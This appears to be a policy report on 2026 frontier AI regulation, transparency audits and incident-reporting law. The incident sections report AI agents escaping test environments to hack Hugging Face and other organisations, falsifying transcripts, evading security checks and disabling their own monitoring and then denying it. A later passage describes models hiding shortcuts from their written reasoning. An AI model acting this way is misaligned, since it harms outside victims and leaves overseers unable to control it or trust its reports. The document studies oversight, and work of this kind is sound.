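Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office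 considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts on October 9 to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

By early December there was no public sign of a fine or an order to restrict a model, which is not surprising after four months. The companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have changed anything. The AI Office may also be understaffed. In 2026 Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported how few of its staff worked on AI safety. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

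### Models that never reach the market

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a developer placing a model "on the market", a concept from product safety law. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own AI research might therefore have none of these duties. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question and goes through the arguments on both sides.

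The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software that makes it usable. It covers systems that a company either places on the market or "puts into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, the Act therefore exempts models that a company uses only internally.

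Pistillo's main argument for covering them runs as follows:

1. To get much work out of a model, a company has to build it into an AI system, for instance by connecting it to the company's code and tools.
2. Supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
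4. So the internal model counts as on the market, and the duties apply.

Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, which supports Pistillo's argument.

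The second step is the weakest. If Larkspur's engineers in Dublin used the model, the company would be using it in the EU. If only its staff in California did, the argument would be much weaker. And a preamble can help a court interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers models and systems that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a model that also helps a company build products has more than one purpose. The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. That could matter a great deal in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, where agents broke out of tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing.

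The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and that the code's duties apply throughout a model's life. The developer of a model on the market may therefore have to answer for what happened before its release. This reply doesn't work for a model that its developer never releases.

Even if the Act covers internal models, the AI Office would learn less about them. Kwon and Casper point out that the code's detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market, so for internal models the main document is the company's general framework. The company also decides which changes to a model are "material" enough to need a new assessment. California's law is clearer because it names internal use.

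### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

Britain relies on AI testing that no law requires. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models that developers agree to share. In December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Voluntary access can evidently be extensive, and in this case the public could read the result. But a developer could refuse the next test, and the institute has no power to delay a release. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

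China's system is closer to licensing and is aimed largely at content. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, the regulator can keep a service off the market by not accepting the filing. The assessment covers politically forbidden material, discrimination and privacy violations, so passing it is little evidence that a model could not escape its developer's control. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content. The filing rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, including those it uses only internally.

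In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or APIs, and that it exempts technology already released as open source. These rules would give the government more control over where Chinese models go but would not give the public any information about the models.

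South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, resembles the EU's rules more than China's. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer earns that much in seconds or minutes, so the law's effect will depend on how much companies want to keep good relations with the ministry.

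Many other countries have less than this. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30 percent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance. The report comes from a program of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and its contributors include several AI companies.

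### The international declarations of 2026

Governments issued a string of statements about AI in the autumn of 2026. None of them legally requires a developer to do anything.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the most specific promises. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9 along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Each signatory can decide for itself whether a test is appropriate.

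Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can urge governments to negotiate but cannot make rules for them.

Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30. The UK Prime Minister's Office wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It plans to pursue the compact while Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But G20 declarations are political commitments, so courts could not enforce even a successful compact against a company without national laws.

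The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have committed themselves to very little in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. An earlier summit, in September, had more practical results. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, though the channel doesn't oblige any company to tell its own government first.

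## What developers disclose, measured by outside audits

Much of the information these laws require goes only to regulators, so there are few official figures on how open developers are. Several research groups have tried to measure openness by scoring what the companies publish. Most frontier developers score less than half the available points, and several have become less open or weakened their safety commitments since 2024.

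### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models produces with researchers at other institutions, has 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator that its disclosures satisfy. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers looked up what ten companies had already published, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58.

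Much of that increase came from asking the companies for information. They made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was easy to provide, such as a statement that a company did not use human labor to create training data.

In the third edition, from December 2025, the average fell to 41. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history, and gave xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Some of the fall in the average may reflect a change in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers revised the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Only 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent, and the team had to gather the information on six companies itself.

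The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 = 49

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the fall. The other half comes from both harder questions and companies disclosing less than before. Seven of the nine returning companies lost points, with Mistral down 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. IBM and the business software company Writer gained points.

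One real decline was in the disclosure of training compute, the amount of computation used in a model's final training run. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, from which anyone could work out that the model was at about one-seventeenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In 2025 the company gave no figure, so it got no point on this indicator.

The index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so AI21 would have earned the same point if its figure had been wrong. Each indicator counts equally, so a company gains as much by publishing its water use as by publishing the level of risk at which it would act. A score of 41 doesn't mean a company has disclosed 41 percent of what a regulator would want to know.

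The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21, are not among the frontier developers that Bommasani and colleagues list. They sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top.

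*The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* (2025), an earlier, smaller study by Americans for Responsible Innovation, also found xAI unusually secretive. It rated seven models on 21 measures. Among the six closed models, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored highest, with 62.5 out of 100, and xAI's Grok-2 scored lowest, with 19.4.

### How firm the safety frameworks are

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions, including how open it is with outsiders. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with a firm commitment earning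 more than a phrase like "we may consider".

The four areas count equally. xAI, for example, got 22 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analyzing them, 5 for reducing them and 16 for governance:

(22 + 21 + 5 + 16) / 4 = 16 percent

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. No company scored 25 percent or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

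Scores are low partly because the standard is based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion from the twelve existing frameworks would score 54 percent. The typical company could therefore triple its score with promises that at least one AI developer has already made.

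The ranking is less reliable than the overall picture. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. AI Lab Watch rates companies on more than their frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework contains a lot of discretionary language. G42, which ranked third, wrote its framework with help from SaferAI, the organization that scored the frameworks.

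In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares these grades with the framework scores for the companies that appear in both studies.

| | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
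|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | F |

All five companies did better on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. A company can evidently be fairly open about a problem without having a good answer to it. Besides disclosure, the information-sharing grade depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey, endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and supported safety regulation, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute as well as for withholding facts.

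The panel also criticized the four highest-ranked companies for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Promises that changed without notice

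A developer can weaken a promise by publishing a new version of its framework without mentioning the change. To measure how often this happens, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments between successive published versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared the changes with what each company said it had changed.

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its framework shows how the measure works. Zhu counted 86 changes that affected the substance of a commitment. Anthropic's announcement clearly identified 28 of them. For another 31 it named the general subject but not what had changed, and it did not mention the remaining 27. That gives two rates of silent change:

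Counting partly announced changes as silent: (31 + 27) / 86 = 67 percent
Counting only unmentioned changes: 27 / 86 = 31 percent

Across all eight revisions that came with some explanation, the rates were 64 and 30 percent. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had referred to AI doubling the speed of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The company dropped the number and the dates from the new version, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

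Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies left 70 percent of these changes unannounced, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write announcements may be more interested in what is new. The companies also added 173 commitments, so a framework can get longer while its existing commitments get weaker.

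SB 53 requires large developers to give reasons when they make a material change, and the EU's code calls for an account of how and why a framework changed. Neither requires a list of the changes. Silent changes were slightly more common in revisions after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (67 percent) than before (60 percent), though eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made any difference. Zhu wants developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would serve much the same purpose. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate framework that it wrote for legal compliance, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

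Zhu's exact percentages are uncertain because deciding whether an announcement covers a change takes judgment. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the results changed by only a few points.

### xAI's framework and SB 53

Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, thinks SB 53's light touch is mostly good. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) complains that a company can comply without saying anything meaningful, and gives xAI's "barebones framework" as the example. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

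The version of the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that xAI published two days before SB 53 took effect largely supports this. It states that it complies with the law, then lists information that the company "may publish", including test results and the share of its code that its own models write. Its only sentence on managing the risks of internal use promises a review of catastrophic risks before "extensive rollout". Even if xAI concluded that a running system was unjustifiably increasing the likelihood of a catastrophe, the framework says only that the company "may" shut the system down.

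The framework has two numerical limits for releasing a model. The first is that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose a model only just met that limit, and someone tried 20 such questions. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer would be

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

In practice the attempts would not be independent, and xAI might suspend the account. The other limit requires the model to lie less than half the time in a test that pressures it to lie.

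The part on biological and chemical weapons lists specific steps that xAI's models should not help with and names the outside experts who helped identify them, so "barebones" is unfair to it. Stelling and colleagues ranked an earlier version second of the twelve for describing how harm might occur. Bullock's complaint applies better to what xAI promises to do about such risks, where Stelling and colleagues gave it 5 percent.

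xAI replaced this version in June 2026. Zhu found 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 10 were new. xAI published no account of the revision at all. The lack of any explanation may be a clearer breach of SB 53 than vague wording, although the law doesn't define a "material" change, which would give xAI something to argue about.

xAI added a page to the December framework to comply with a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. The page puts the size of its datasets at "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a range that wide leaves an outsider's estimate uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

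The company is also challenging AB 2013 as a violation of its freedom of speech, and the case has reached a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### Whether the statements are true

Outsiders can confirm that a company has not published its training compute, or that it has removed a promise from its framework. It is much harder for them to tell whether the information a company does publish is true, or whether the company acts on it.

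xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their own study, because they scored the promise and not the conduct. They also point out that an early draft of the framework had set specific limits on capability. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and the final version, which xAI published the following month, left them out. A comparison of documents was enough to reveal that. It would not have been enough if xAI had kept the limits and reported a false result.

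The ratings can also be too low. A company with careful internal practices but a short framework would score badly, so the ratings might reward good writing. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should publish these particular practices, since outsiders can hold them only to what they have made public.

Outside testing should make a developer's claims more believable, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to report AI tests, with a score for how completely a developer documents a test. It warns that companies could present a high score as proof that the test itself was good, even though a developer could fully document a test that was far too easy.

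Someone has to see the records behind a disclosure to check whether it is true. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

### Models that stay inside the company

The ratings mostly cover models that the public can use. Wan and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, and only 3 of the 34 questions in the Future of Life Institute's survey were about internal deployment.

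That is a growing problem, because the strongest models may not be the ones on sale. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An outsider who read every published system card would still know little about these models.

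California receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't specify what facts about the models they should contain. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list. It applies to any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research, training or safety testing, even if the public can use the model too. Companies would disclose four kinds of information:

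- Capabilities: how the internal models differ from the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research ability, and how much of the company's internal computing they use
- Usage: what work they do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors
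- Governance: who may use the models, what uses the company forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behavior

Suppose a company reported that in January its models usually worked for minutes without human direction, and that a human expert reviewed 90 percent of changes to the training process. If it then reported that by June the models worked for days and experts reviewed 30 percent, outsiders would learn, without needing to know its training methods, that the company was handing over its research to AI faster than it was checking the results.

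Companies have some good reasons to hesitate about disclosure. If a company revealed a sudden shift of computing power to internal use, rivals could infer that a new model was coming or speed up their own research. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or even a model trying to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries, delay some facts, and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. Companies would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

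Their reply to the fear of bad publicity is less convincing. They argue that a developer benefits from identifying worrying uses of its models before they cause an incident, but a company can do that without disclosing what it finds. If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with the most worrying findings have the most reason to stay silent.

Outsiders with access to a company's systems can find problems that the company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Rein found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have disclosed.

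### Useful disclosures that earn no points

A developer can also teach outsiders something by admitting a mistake. Many AI models write out their reasoning, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Suppose a developer penalized a model during training for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. The model might then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of taking fewer.

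For example, a model might take shortcuts on 30 of 100 tasks both before and after the penalty, but mention 20 of them in its written reasoning before and only 5 after. Anyone who read only that reasoning would think cheating had fallen by three quarters, when it had not changed.

If the developer published an account of this mistake, other developers could avoid it, and a regulator could ask them whether they had ever made it. The account would not raise the developer's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because none of the 100 indicators covers errors in training. Outsiders would have to take the developer's word for the figures, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, so the account would be easier to believe than a favorable test result.

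## What AI incidents showed about the reporting rules

In 2026, AI agents from at least three developers got into other organizations' computer systems during training or testing. (An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps with little or no human direction.) These were the first real test of incident-reporting laws. The public learned about the incidents from victims, journalists and the developers' voluntary statements, and there is no sign that any frontier AI law required these disclosures.

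### How the incidents came to light

The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Agents running on the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents, 700 of which took part in the attack.

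According to a timeline by the security firm Rescana, the intrusion began on July 11 and Hugging Face contained it on July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI found evidence in its own logs on July 18 and 19, and publicly identified itself as the source on July 21.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The company wrote on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the activity. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that by the company's own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Both could be roughly true if Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to check its logs. Either way, Hugging Face stopped the attack within about two days, while OpenAI took at least a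 week to notice that its own agents were responsible.

Other incidents had happened earlier but came to light later.

| Incident | How it became known | Report to a regulator under a frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| A German wiki, spring: agents took over a dormant site and used it to exchange messages | Reuters reported it, and OpenAI then confirmed it | OpenAI reported it to the EU, on an undisclosed date |
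| RubyGems, May: agents flooded a public library of Ruby code with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | It came to light after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI did not report it to the EU's AI Office |
| Australian Medicare portal, June: an agent got into a non-public government health portal | The Australian government learned of it in September | OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |
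| Hugging Face, July | The victim announced it, and OpenAI identified itself five days later | OpenAI reported it to the AI Office; California said that it did not qualify |

The Medicare case had the longest known delay. The Australian government didn't know about the break-in for about three months, so during that time it couldn't check what the intruder had seen or close the security gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

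Victims are often the first to disclose a hack because the law already requires them to. In California, companies that lose people's data in a hack must disclose the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a company whose AI carried out the hack has no comparable duty to inform the public.

### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

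SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage) materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
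4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it could meet the definition only as deception. Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for deception in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026).

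They weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might just have used every available means to finish their task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Later evidence makes deception more likely. LawAI reports that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own work. METR and Redwood Research, which assessed the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

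SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the reporting condition, and their view fits the text better than KQED's reading that the law excludes this kind of test.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. On a generous reading, agents that can break into one company without human direction could do the same to a hospital or a power company, so the breach showed a greater danger of mass harm. Arnold and Llerena reply that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the danger in that sense, and that this breach came nowhere near causing 50 deaths. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase is "material", or what baseline to measure it from.

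SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and LawAI notes that public information does not confirm whether the internal prototype mainly responsible for the incident passed that threshold. If it did not, the law's reporting rules would not cover its deception.

Each uncertain condition makes it easier for a company to conclude that it need not report. Suppose its lawyers thought that an incident had a 70 percent chance of meeting each of these four conditions, and that the conditions were independent:

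0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24 percent

They could reasonably advise against reporting an incident that probably met every condition taken separately.

The other break-ins fit the definition even less well. The RubyGems packages targeted the library's users, while the definition covers only deception of the developer. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October comes closer to meeting it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whether OpenAI should have reported the episode to California again depends on whether it demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did report it,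 because the reports are confidential.

Even if the Hugging Face breach had qualified, the state would have learned little from the report. A report has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI had published nearly all of that by July 21, but not the date. Neither company had disclosed the date when Fortune (2026) wrote about the case on July 24.

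Arnold and Llerena list what people needed to know to judge how worrying the breach was: how secure the test environment had been, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. OpenAI answered part of this in its August technical report, concluding that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. That may be the most useful fact in the case for a regulator, but SB 53's reporting rules would not have required OpenAI to disclose it.

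### The same breach under the EU's definition

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of how critical infrastructure is managed or operated
- a breach of obligations in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

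Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as medical software, before they added rules for general-purpose models. The Hugging Face breach did not harm anyone's health. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI found no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects in this context. The agents damaged none, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

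The European Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Commission's examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so breaches by a model evidently count too. The code of practice that OpenAI signed also requires a report if a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts.

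It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that are not on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal prototype. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, the day the agents first tried to leave the test environment, according to Rescana. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that the report then had to cover every model with a significant role. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident fell outside the Act, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

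So the duty applies if "serious incident" includes cyberattacks, if it includes attacks by a model, and if Sol's part in the incident outweighs the exemption for testing. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. It did not report the RubyGems incident, although packages that try to steal credentials could also count as a cyberattack. Perhaps it judged that incident less serious, but the definition is so unclear that companies largely decide for themselves what to report.

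The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki incident but would not disclose when OpenAI sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the incident happened in the spring. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, warned that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

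### What came out later, and what is still missing

While reviewing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched for other cases. On July 28 it wrote that its models had accessed a few accounts on other services, but that it had found nothing as severe or as large. More serious cases followed. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists the German wiki, the Medicare portal and a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by October 16, most of them from May or June. The first findings therefore understated the number and severity of the cases, yet SB 53 makes updates to an incident report optional.

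The published list is probably far from complete. California's complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the 19 published cases were all among them, the public would have known about fewer than

19 / 80 = 24 percent

The two figures may not count the same things, since an agent can misbehave without its developer losing control of it. But the larger figure became public only because the state began an investigation and then sued.

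Other developers have also had incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. KQED warned in July that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean they had had no incidents. Google later revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May. When a company discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no incidents, failed to detect them or chose not to report them.

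This makes public counts a bad way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 40 incidents in a year, notices 20 and publishes them all. Another has 100, notices 10 and publishes 5. The first looks four times as dangerous, even though it had fewer than half as many incidents. Independent records don't correct for this. The AI Incident Database, for example, had linked 12 published reports to its entry on the Hugging Face breach, but could not have made an entry for a breach nobody had written about.

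One clear incident is enough to show that a definition fails to cover a serious event. We can't tell from the known incidents how often such events happen, whether they are becoming more common, or which developer is safest. The rise in disclosures after July could reflect more capable agents, better monitoring, or just more pressure to publish.

Employees can supply some of the missing information. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

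By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism deserves attention because outsiders depend on those reports. But no incident-reporting rule would have brought it to a regulator, because a judgment about a company's culture is not an incident. His criticism is also harder to check than a log file, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

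### The enforcement record by December 2026

By early December 2026, no public record showed a fine or court order under SB 53, the only state frontier AI law in force. Regulators and prosecutors had started several investigations, mostly using older legal powers.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, after a group of states had written to the company demanding transparency. Alabama has no frontier AI law. By early September, more than a dozen states had joined Alabama's investigation and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own, according to Shopifreaks (2026), a newsletter citing Politico. Bonta, who had negotiated security commitments from OpenAI during its 2025 restructuring, served a subpoena at the end of September. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*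 that reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers had appeared the day before.

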